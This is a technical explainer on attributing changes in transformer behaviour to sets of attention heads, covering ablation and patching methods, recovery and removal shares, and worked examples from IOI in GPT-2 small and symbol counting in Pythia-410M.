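# Attributing changes in model behaviour to subsets of attention heads

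## Attention heads, model scores and the change to be explained

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Most language models are transformers, which do part of this computation in attention heads. These are small parallel units, from about a hundred to a few thousand per model, that move information from one token position to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, often want to know how much a particular group of heads contributes to a model's behaviour. They usually start from a change in a number that measures this behaviour, which they may have caused by altering a name in the prompt, disabling a component or training the model further. Attributing the change to a group of heads means working out what fraction of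 it the group accounts for.

That fraction is hard to determine, mainly because heads in later layers use the output of heads in earlier layers, so what one head adds can depend on the state of the others.

### Inside a transformer layer

Much of this research describes transformers in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so after any layer the stream equals the embedding plus all outputs so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one number per vocabulary token.

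A head does its work in a few steps. From the stream at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors, by multiplying with three learned matrices. To fill position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to i, and a softmax turns these products into attention weights A(i,j), which are positive and sum to 1. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix. With x(j) for the stream at position j and W_V and W_O for the value and output matrices, the head adds to the stream at position i

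h(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · x(j).

The weights A settle which positions the information comes from; the two matrices settle what the head carries over and in what form.

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions to the stream, leaving normalisation aside. The layer first adds the outputs of all its heads. Then the MLP, a feed-forward network that handles each token position separately, takes the updated stream and adds its own output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's output, but every later layer receives the sum.

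The stream is a sum of contributions, so attribution by head is natural up to a point. But the final score is not a simple sum of what each head would contribute alone, because the softmax in later heads, the MLPs and the final normalisation are all non-linear functions of the stream. Elhage and colleagues got their cleanest results on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success in understanding MLP layers.

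In the original design, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. Many newer models share some of these between heads to save time, because a model generating text has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's query heads into groups. The heads in a group keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. On the T5 XXL model, eight groups gave an average benchmark result of 47.1, against 47.2 for ordinary attention, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51.

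Grouped-query attention makes it harder to say what counts as one head. Each query head still has its own attention weights and its own output, which a researcher can replace separately, but changing a key or value matrix changes every head in the group. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied six Llama and Qwen models, all of which use grouped-query attention. The heads they found to matter for a task sometimes belonged to the same group. They suggest that a capability may rely on one shared set of keys and values that several heads use in parallel. If so, counting the heads separately makes the mechanism look more spread out than it is.

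### A standard task and its scores

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known test case for head attribution in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible but wrong one is "John", the subject. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

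GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, with far fewer heads and less training text, but researchers still use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the known IOI mechanism the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model.

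A score is the number whose change needs explaining, and on this task there are several candidates. The logit of a token is the model's raw output value for it. The softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels in their ratio, and

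P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit difference).

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 for IOI, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Accuracy is the share of prompts the model gets right.

The choice of score affects the result even before any head is modified. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the correct and incorrect names over 100,000 prompts. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This is probably lower than 99.3% because the higher figure compares only the two names, while ordinary accuracy requires the correct name to beat every other token in the vocabulary, including "the" and "him".

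Most researchers in this line of work prefer the logit difference for attribution because accuracy is coarse. If an intervention cuts the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 0.5 on a prompt, the model loses six sevenths of its margin, but "Mary" still has the higher logit, so accuracy doesn't change. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds a reason to prefer the difference to a single logit or probability, which is that it cancels out the effect of any head that raises both names equally and so plays no part in choosing between them.

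Using probability as the score can also hide heads that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed on IOI in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They tested heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both of the heads known to work against the right answer when they used the logit difference, but only one when they used probability on the same kind of prompt pairs. This can happen because a probability already near zero has little room to fall.

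Accuracy is still useful for tasks with no natural pair of competing tokens, such as maths word problems that take a paragraph of reasoning. Bair and colleagues therefore use accuracy on benchmark questions.

### What the heads do in the IOI task

Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. A circuit is a part of the model that carries out a given behaviour. According to them, this one finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Four kinds of head matter most for what follows.

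- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last token. They attend to the earlier names, mostly to the correct one, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a random name, that name landed among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry information about the repeated subject to the last token. There it enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to "John".
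- Negative name-mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but push the logit of the attended name down. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction and so keep the model from large losses when it is wrong.
- Backup name-mover heads, eight of them, normally do little of this copying, and they take it over when a researcher disables the regular name-mover heads, a case of what is now called self-repair.

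The remaining heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred before and pass this information to the S-inhibition heads. The circuit is therefore a chain of detection, inhibition and copying, and it also has backup heads. Both features make it harder to assign each head a share of the change.

### Disabling heads and exchanging their outputs

To find out what a head contributes, researchers replace its output and run the rest of the model as usual. Ablation means replacing the output with something uninformative, such as a vector of zeros in zero ablation. Zero ablation is easy to do, and Bair and colleagues use it throughout. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and object that zero is an arbitrary value. They argue that later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant, so removing it can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task.

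Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the effect depends on the choice of set. An average over IOI prompts would still preserve the information that some name occurs twice, because this is true of every prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different random names, separately for each template to keep the grammar fixed.

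Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on one other input, so the replacement is something the head really produces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this tends to keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions than using zeros or averages does.

Patching means replacing a head's output with the value from another run, whether on another input or in another model. Resample ablation is a kind of patching in which the source is chosen to be uninformative. Zhang and Nanda describe the usual experiment as three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the internal values. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with its value from the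 first run. If the logit of "Paris" is higher than in the second run, the component carried something that matters for the answer.

The share of a change attributed to a head applies only to the difference between the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces how the model handles landmarks, while swapping an English sentence about the Colosseum for an Italian one traces how it handles language. Heads that treat both prompts alike are not detected, however important they are to the model's output.

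Disabling heads predates this work on circuits. In 2019 two groups removed heads from translation models and found that many were dispensable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in an English–French model and scored its translations with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, and in half of those cases the translation improved. When they pruned heads cumulatively across the whole model, they could remove only about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, a language-understanding model, without noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply beyond that.

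Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further, pruning 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU. But they kept training the encoder while they pruned, which let the remaining heads adapt, whereas Michel and colleagues did not retrain at all. Their figure therefore measures how many heads a model can learn to do without, while Michel and colleagues' figure measures how many a finished model can lose. Testing heads individually can also mislead attribution. In Michel and colleagues' study, a large majority of the encoder heads looked unnecessary one at a time, but this does not mean that they could all be removed together.

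### One function for three kinds of change

The changes that researchers try to explain come in three kinds: between two inputs to one model, between an intact and an ablated model, and between two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning. One piece of notation covers them all. Give every head a "before" state and an "after" state. For any set S of heads, let v(S) be the score when the heads in S are in their "after" state and all other heads are in their "before" state. Then v(no heads) is the starting point and v(all heads) the end point, and

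score after − score before = [v(all heads) − v(no heads)] + remainder.

The remainder is the part of the change that comes through MLPs or embeddings, so exchanging heads cannot produce it. The researcher can calculate two fractions of the change directly from v. The removal share of a set of heads is the fraction that disappears when the researcher returns that set to "before", and its recovery share is the fraction that appears when the researcher switches only that set to "after".

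To compare two inputs, the researcher runs the model on the "before" prompt and overwrites the outputs of the heads in S with those stored from the "after" prompt. The other heads are usually recomputed, so their outputs respond to the patched heads upstream. Freezing them would block these indirect routes and give a different v. If both prompts end in the same token at the same position, as IOI prompts from one template do, patching all the heads reproduces the "after" score exactly, with no remainder. This is because the changed names can reach the last position only through heads, so the MLPs there receive the same residual stream as in the "after" run and return the same outputs. A remainder appears if the last tokens differ or if the researcher holds the MLPs at their "before" values.

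For ablation, "before" is the ablated state and "after" is the intact one. Wang and colleagues' F(C) is the mean logit difference with everything outside the circuit C ablated. This is the same as v(C), except that they count a head separately at each token position. F is 3.56 for the intact model and 3.10 for their circuit.

Adding heads to S does not steadily increase v. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched head outputs from three-name prompts into IOI prompts. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, but replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. When only the circuit's heads are replaced, the other 118 push the model towards the wrong name, so replacing them too raises the logit difference.

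Attention heads almost never account for the whole change between two versions of a model, because training usually alters MLPs and embeddings too. Suppose fine-tuning raises a logit difference from 1 to 6, and putting all the fine-tuned heads into the old model raises it to 4. The heads then account for 3 of the 5 logits, leaving 2 unexplained. Swapping weights instead of outputs adds another difficulty in models with grouped-query attention, where the heads in a group share keys and values, so the key and value weights can only be swapped for the whole group at once.

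MLPs may matter a good deal even in experiments that don't exchange them. Wang and colleagues left them alone in their main experiments. In a side test, the model could still do the task when they disabled any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they disabled all the MLPs after the first. Saying that heads account for all of an IOI change therefore means that they do so with the MLPs working as usual.

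In principle, v contains all the information about how the heads share a change, but nobody can tabulate it because 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Attribution methods differ in which few values of v they measure or approximate, and in how they turn those values into shares.

### An example with three heads

With three heads, the full table has only eight rows, one for each subset. Let the heads be A, B and C, and let the score be a logit difference that rises from 0 to 4, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^4, or about 55. The three heads account for the whole change. Head C adds 1 logit whatever the others are doing, and A and B add the other 3 in one of two ways. In the "both needed" version, A and B add 3 logits together and nothing separately. In the "either suffices" version, either one alone adds all 3, and the second adds nothing more.

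| Heads in the "after" state | v(S), both needed | v(S), either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 |
| A, C | 1 | 4 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 |

Let a, b and c each equal 1 if the corresponding head is in its "after" state and 0 otherwise. Then v = c + 3ab when the first two heads are both needed, and v = c + 3(a + b − ab) when either of them suffices.

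Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two patterns as AND and OR gates and suggest where they might occur in a transformer. A later head that depends on an earlier one gives something like "both needed". For example, a name-mover head relies on the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention. Redundant heads give something like "either suffices", and their example is backup heads. Real backup is usually incomplete, so real values tend to match these patterns only approximately.

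The two versions start and end at the same scores, and C behaves identically in both. They differ only in the four rows where exactly one of A and B is in its "after" state.

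## Replacing a set of heads and computing its fraction of the change

A researcher who tests head A or head B alone measures exactly those four rows, so A's share depends on which of the rows the researcher uses.

### One experiment from start to finish

In an example experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the "after" prompt is an ordinary IOI prompt. The "before" prompt uses the same template with three other names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so nothing in it favours "Mary" over "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, storing the output of every head at every token position and recording the two scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs, and the change to be explained averaged 3.68 logits.

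The researcher then chooses which heads to replace and at which token positions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads at all positions. Other researchers replace them only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. This leaves out whatever those heads do at earlier positions.

The researcher has to replace a head's output before the layer's output matrix is applied. In most transformer code, the heads of a layer write their results side by side into one long vector, so each head has its own stretch of numbers. The output matrix then multiplies the whole vector, which makes every number a mixture of all the heads. On a copying task, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's stretch before the output matrix with zeroing the same positions after it, an easy mistake to make if the software only gives access to the layer's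 final output. The effects of individual heads under the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

The researcher then runs the model again and replaces all the chosen outputs with the prepared values in the same forward pass, so the combined replacement affects later heads and MLPs. Replacing the heads in separate runs and adding up the effects gives the same result only if the heads don't affect each other's contributions.

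The effect of replacing a head's output can depend more on how later components react than on the output itself. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30. They changed its answer from 17 to 15 by editing a single MLP value, then undid the change by replacing either the output of one attention head or the outputs of the other heads together. The two replacements made similar immediate contributions to the output and both restored 17, but their effects on the final log-odds differed by 0.119. When Huang and Liu held the MLP outputs of the next two layers fixed, the gap fell to 0.0025. The fraction of a change attributed to a set of heads can therefore depend on whether later MLPs are free to react or held fixed.

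The last steps are to read off the score and divide by the total change.

### Recovery share and removal share

The researcher can start from either prompt. Starting from the "before" prompt and putting only the set S in its "after" state gives

recovery share of S = (v(S) − v(none)) / (v(all) − v(none)).

Starting from the "after" prompt and returning only S to its "before" state gives

removal share of S = (v(all) − v(all without S)) / (v(all) − v(none)).

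In the three-head example, the denominator is always 4. In the "both needed" version, switching on A alone leaves the score at 0, so A's recovery share is 0. Returning A to "before" while B and C stay switched on lowers the score to 1, so A's removal share is (4 − 1)/4, or 75%. In the "either suffices" version, switching on A alone raises the score to 3, so its recovery share is 75%. Returning A to "before" leaves the score at 4, because B still supplies all 3 logits, so its removal share is 0.

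| | Both needed: recovery | Both needed: removal | Either suffices: recovery | Either suffices: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sum of the three | 25% | 175% | 175% | 25% |
| A and B as one set | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Head C gets 25% each time because it adds its logit regardless of the other heads. A and B together get a stable 75% when the researcher treats them as one set. The numbers conflict only when the researcher tries to split that 75% between them.

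The removal share of S is always 100% minus the recovery share of all the other heads, because returning S to "before" leaves every other head in its "after" state. Wang and colleagues' F(C), once normalised, is the recovery share of the circuit C, and it does not directly measure what happens when the circuit is missing.

The recovery and removal shares differ widely for the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44. The 26 heads inside it therefore preserve 2.24 of the 3.68 logits on their own, a recovery share of 61%. Replacing those 26 heads instead lowers the logit difference by 4.75, a removal share of 129%.

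Recovery and removal shares can differ even more for single heads. Name-mover head 9.9 adds 2.575 logits when it alone is in its "after" state, a recovery share of 70%. Returning it to "before" in an otherwise intact run removes only 0.294 logits, a removal share of 8%. The nine heads that help to detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find all nine among the top 26 heads when ranking by removal, but only one when ranking by recovery. The gap between a head's two figures is its interaction with the rest of the model.

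### What the shares say about necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures noising and denoising. Noising puts "before" outputs into the "after" run and shows which outputs are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts "after" outputs into the "before" run and shows which are sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing reward models (models that score texts, often to train other models), uses the same interpretation. It applies noising by default and divides the change in the score difference between the preferred and rejected texts by the original difference. A value of 1 means the replacement removes the whole preference.

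Both words need qualifying. A removal share of 75% means that three quarters of the change disappears without this head's "after" output while everything else stays in its "after" state. It doesn't mean that the head produces three quarters of the change, since B in the example also has 75%. A recovery share of 75% means that the head's "after" output is enough to cause three quarters of the change in a model that otherwise behaves as it did "before". The embeddings, the MLPs and the other heads are still running, so even a share of 100% doesn't show that the head could do the task without them.

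Low values are harder to interpret. A has a removal share of 0% in the "either suffices" version and a recovery share of 0% in the "both needed" version, yet it takes part in the mechanism in both. A researcher would need both shares to be low to conclude that a head plays no role, and with three or more heads even that is not enough. If any two of three heads suffice for the whole change, both shares are 0% for every head.

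A removal share can also be large simply because the replacement disrupts the model in general. Such disruption is less likely to explain a large recovery share, because random damage seldom moves a score towards a particular target.

The most important heads can also differ between the two tests. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, examined a transformer that predicts missing values in tables and has three heads in each of the 18 layers they studied. The task was to predict a·b + c from the three numbers. Ablating head 2 of layer 0 had the largest effect, about five times that of any other head. But when they patched clean outputs into a corrupted run, head 2 of layer 6 and head 0 of layer 13 restored the most. Gupta and colleagues describe head 2 as most necessary in one layer and most restorable in another, but heads with the same number in different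 layers have separate weights, so it seems safer to treat them as different heads.

### What to put in place of a head's output

The replacement value defines the "before" state, so it affects both v(none) and the size of the change. In 2019, Michel and colleagues replaced head outputs with zeros. According to the survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), later researchers turned to mean ablation, partly to avoid values that never occur in normal operation. The guides by Zhang and Nanda (2023) and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) focus on replacing a head's output with its value on a paired prompt.

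*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 on average and by 2.3 on the current prompt, and nothing later reacts to it. Zero ablation then lowers the logit difference by 2.3, and mean ablation lowers it by 0.3. The average contribution of 2 is present on both inputs in a comparison, so it can't explain a change between them, and zero ablation would greatly overstate the head's contribution to that change.

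In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The main analysis therefore replaces the heads' outputs with zeros, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on these heads under complete removal.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two further methods. Optimal ablation replaces an output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, so it measures the least damage a constant replacement can do. Gaussian noising adds random noise to the input embeddings, which corrupts the whole run rather than one head.

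The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. Bair and colleagues disabled the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Zero ablation lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, with standard deviations of about 6 points across subsamples of the data. On plain arithmetic the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Mean ablation did slightly less damage in both cases, as expected if it leaves the constant part of each head's output in place, but the differences are within the spread. Disabling five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6%, so both methods support the conclusion that the selected heads matter much more than random ones.

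The IOI circuit is more sensitive to the choice of replacement values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, replaced everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Values from single three-name prompts gave systematically lower results than averages over 100 such prompts, and the result rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged. This is probably because the names in a single prompt interfere with the task, while a large average mostly cancels them out. Whatever the reason, the share attributed to the circuit depends partly on the number of prompts averaged, which many readers would take for a technical detail.

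When the replacement comes from a paired prompt, the result also depends on that prompt's content. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the three-name prompts with prompts that merely swap the two names. Swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs. Head 5.5 ranks second by removal with three-name prompts, but with swapped names it falls out of the top 26, as do the other three heads of its type. The removal and recovery shares agree more closely with swapped prompts, with a rank correlation across heads of 0.919, compared with 0.509 for three-name prompts. A researcher can therefore bring the two shares closer together by choosing very similar prompts, but the experiment then answers a narrower question.

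### Getting the fraction right

Dividing by the total change can produce misleading figures, most simply when that change is small. An error of 0.1 logits in the numerator shifts the fraction by 2.5 percentage points if the total change is 4 logits, and by 50 points if it is 0.2 logits. Prompt pairs with almost no total change should be left out, or at least reported in logits.

Studies also differ in the denominator they use for the fraction. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements either honestly or falsely. They then replaced head outputs in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. A handful of heads accounted for most of the effect on the answer, while the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They normalised the change in the logit difference by dividing it by the logit difference before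 patching. If the logit difference is 3 in the honest run and −3 in the lying run, a patch that brings it to 0 counts as 100% on this measure, but as 50% of the change between the two runs.

Shares can fall below 0 or exceed 100%. The removal share of 129% for the IOI circuit implies a recovery share of −29% for the heads outside it, which means that on their own those heads push the score further from the target than it was at the start. Gupta and colleagues found recoveries of −25.5% and −18.5% for two late heads in the table model, on a task with 50 input numbers. They suggest that the clean and corrupted runs had diverged so far by those layers that a clean output disrupted the corrupted run. Capping shares at 0 and 100% would hide that some heads push the score away from the target.

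You also need to decide how to score overshooting. If the target is a change of 2 logits and the patched heads produce 3, the plain recovery share is 150%. How this compares with 50% depends on the purpose. If the aim is to reproduce the "after" behaviour, the two should count equally, because each misses by 1 logit.

To average over prompts, we can either take the mean of the per-prompt fractions or divide the average recovery by the average change, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a set of heads recovers 2 logits of a 4-logit change on one prompt and 0.3 logits of a 0.1-logit change on another. The fractions are 50% and 300%, so their mean is 175%, but dividing the average recovery by the average change gives 2.3/4.1, or 56%. The second method is usually safer because a prompt with almost no change can't dominate it. However, it can fail when changes have opposite signs. For example,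 if one prompt goes up by 3 logits and another goes down by 3, the average change is zero and the ratio is undefined.

For accuracy, the lower end of the scale is chance rather than zero. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and 65% after an ablation. Guessing would get 50%, so the model has lost 15 of the 30 points that reflect any ability, or half. Measured from zero, the loss would be 15 of 80 points, or 19%. Counting answers is also coarse. In Huang and Liu's study, interventions on one new prompt still shifted the log-odds in the expected direction, but the model answered 17 every time.

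Probability distorts the shares in another way, because it flattens out near 0 and 1. If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50.0% for the right answer, 1 to 73.1%, 3 to 95.3% and 4 to 98.2%. In the three-head example, switching on head C alone raises the probability from 50.0% to 73.1%, which is 48% of the total change. Returning only C to "before" lowers it from 98.2% to 95.3%, which is 6%. In logits, C acted independently of the other heads and had 25% on both measures, so the gap between 48% and 6% comes entirely from the choice of score.

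### Counting symbols in Pythia-410M

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) combines removal and recovery in a single search for important heads. It uses Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers of 16 heads each. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mixture of B's and C's, followed by 50 A's and an instruction to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The score is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". The change to be explained, Δ, is the shift in this score when the number of B's rises from 50 to 150.

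The experiments used four orders of the letters: all the B's first ("front"), all the C's first ("back"), B's and C's alternating with the surplus at the end ("interleaved"), and random. In every case, head outputs were replaced only at the last position of the prompt.

The first of their two measures is

shrink(S) = 1 − |Δ_abl(S)| / |Δ|,

where Δ_abl(S) is the shift that remains when the heads in S output zero on both kinds of prompt. Shrink is close to a removal share, but it returns the heads to a common neutral value instead of to their "before" outputs. The second measure is

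match(S) = 1 − |Δ − Γ(S)| / |Δ|,

where Γ(S) is how far the score moves towards the other condition when the heads in S take their average outputs from that condition. Li and colleagues compute match in both directions and average the two. If 50 B's is the "before" state, patching from 150 into 50 gives a recovery share, and patching from 50 into 150 gives a removal share, although they use the word "recovery" for both.

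The absolute values penalise overshooting. If Δ is 2 logits and ablation changes it to −0.5, the plain fraction removed is 125%, but shrink is 0.75. Both absolute-value measures have a maximum of 1 and can fall far below zero.

### Choosing the heads jointly

Pythia-410M has 384 heads, too many to test every possible set. Li and colleagues first ranked all of them by a low-compute estimate of each head's direct effect, for which they also derive an error bound, and kept the top 192. They tested these one at a time by ablation and patching and kept the 48 with the best average of shrink and match. They then built a set greedily, at each step trying every remaining candidate together with the heads already chosen and adding the one that gave the whole set the highest score. They stopped once shrink reached 0.85 and match reached 0.70, or after 12 heads.

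They scored the whole set each time, so a head that only duplicated one already in the set added little to the score. For comparison, they drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, so that depth alone could not explain a difference between the chosen set and the random ones.

| Order of the letters | Δ in logits | Heads chosen | Shrink | Match | Random sets: shrink | Random sets: match (from 150 into 50 only) |
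|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Back | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Interleaved | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

One head accounts for nearly the whole shift when the B's come first, but 12 heads account for only about two thirds of it when the C's come first. The order of the letters can therefore affect how concentrated the shift is in a few heads, even when the number of each letter stays the same. The single-head result is less impressive because the shift it explains is only 0.239 logits.

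The two directions of match agree well for these sets, at 0.998 and 0.950 for the front order and no more than 0.05 apart for any of the others. For head 9.9 in the IOI task, by contrast, they were 70% and 8%. It presumably helps that the search favours sets that do well in both directions. Treating interacting heads as one set also removes much of the conflict, as it did for A and B in the three-head example.

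Li and colleagues selected heads on one batch of prompts and evaluated them on another, but the batches contain different text only for the random order. Each of the other three orders allows just one sequence per count, so both batches consist of copies of the same text. They got better evidence by testing the same heads on pairs of new counts, such as 25 and 175, where average shrink was still between 0.61 and 0.84, and match between 0.69 and 0.87. For the random order, they also repeated the entire search 99 times with the labels "50" and "150" randomly swapped within pairs. None of these searches did as well as the original, which is evidence against the possibility that the search would find an equally good set in any data.

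The greedy search was only partly better than simpler rankings. Compared with taking the heads with the largest estimated direct effects, it raised match in the back order from 0.648 to 0.759 but lowered shrink from 0.704 to 0.655. Both methods met the two thresholds in the same three orders. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison changes both the search's goal and its procedure, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing heads jointly.

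In pools of eight heads, small enough to test all 256 subsets, between 17% and 31% of the possible additions of a head made the combined score worse. The greedy choice still scored at most 0.043 below the best subset on the data used for selection.

### How far a chosen set carries over

Head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10) explains the front order. The 12 heads for the back order don't include it, yet when Li and colleagues patched those 12 in the front order, they reached a match of 0.958, almost the same as with 10.2 alone. So two sets with no head in common can each recover nearly the whole change. This may be because 10.2 acts through later heads, so that patching those heads also brings in its effect. Either way, a recovery share near 100% for one set doesn't rule out a similar share for another.

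The three heads for the interleaved order include 10.2, and their match in the front order is −0.467. Much of this low value comes from the small denominator. The shift in the front order is only 0.239 logits, so patching missed the target by about 0.35 logits. In the back order, where the shift is 1.965 logits, the same miss would give a match of 0.82.

When Li and colleagues replaced the same heads only at the positions of the letters, shrink was at most 0.06, so these shares reflect what the heads write at the end of the prompt, not any earlier processing.

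Changing the pair of answer words tests whether the heads are involved in the counting or are specific to the answer words. The set chosen for "various" and "successful" had a shrink of 0.772 for "yes" and "no", but only 0.382 for "cat" and "dog". A set found by a new search on "cat" and "dog" reached 0.642. In a scan of 256 random word pairs across the four orders, the original heads met both thresholds in only 6% of the combinations.

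The choice of replacement value had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues kept the sets fixed and tried eight combinations, including zeros, means, outputs from a matching prompt, outputs from random prompts and artificial values with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Under the least favourable combination, shrink was 0.81 in the front order and 0.52 in the back order, and match was 0.84 and 0.57. The heads stay important under all eight, but some sets no longer meet the thresholds, so the exact share depends on the method.

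### From letters to written reports

Li and colleagues then asked whether heads found with strings of letters also matter for ordinary language. Each new prompt contained 16 short reports about an item that was in one of two states, such as valid or invalid. Half of the reports named a state directly, and the other half ruled one out, so "The item is not invalid" supported "valid". Every prompt mentioned both states equally often, so the model couldn't find the answer by counting words. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether more reports supported one state than the other, and it was asked this in both directions for each set of reports.

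With the reports split 12 to 4, Pythia-410M got 77.2% of the answers right. Li and colleagues then ablated three kinds of eight-head sets. They had chosen the first using only letter prompts with yes/no answers, the second using written reports with other states and wordings, and the third at random with the same number of heads per layer.

| Heads ablated | Shrink | Match | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
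|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on letters | 0.428 | 0.463 | 8.2 |
| Chosen on written reports | 0.734 | 0.766 | 15.2 |
| Random, matched by layer | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.8 |

The model scores 27.2 points above the chance level of 50%. The heads chosen on letters account for 30% of this margin, those chosen on reports for 56% and the random ones for 3%. So a search that used no sentences found heads that clearly matter for reading these reports, though only about half as much as the heads chosen on reports.

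The result leaves open what the heads do. The shared heads may weigh up evidence in some general way, or they may only help to produce one of the two answers, since both tasks end in "yes" or "no". The "cat" and "dog" result somewhat supports the second possibility, because it shows that the effect of a set can depend heavily on the answer words. The two chosen sets also share an average of three to four of their eight heads, which could explain part of the transfer.

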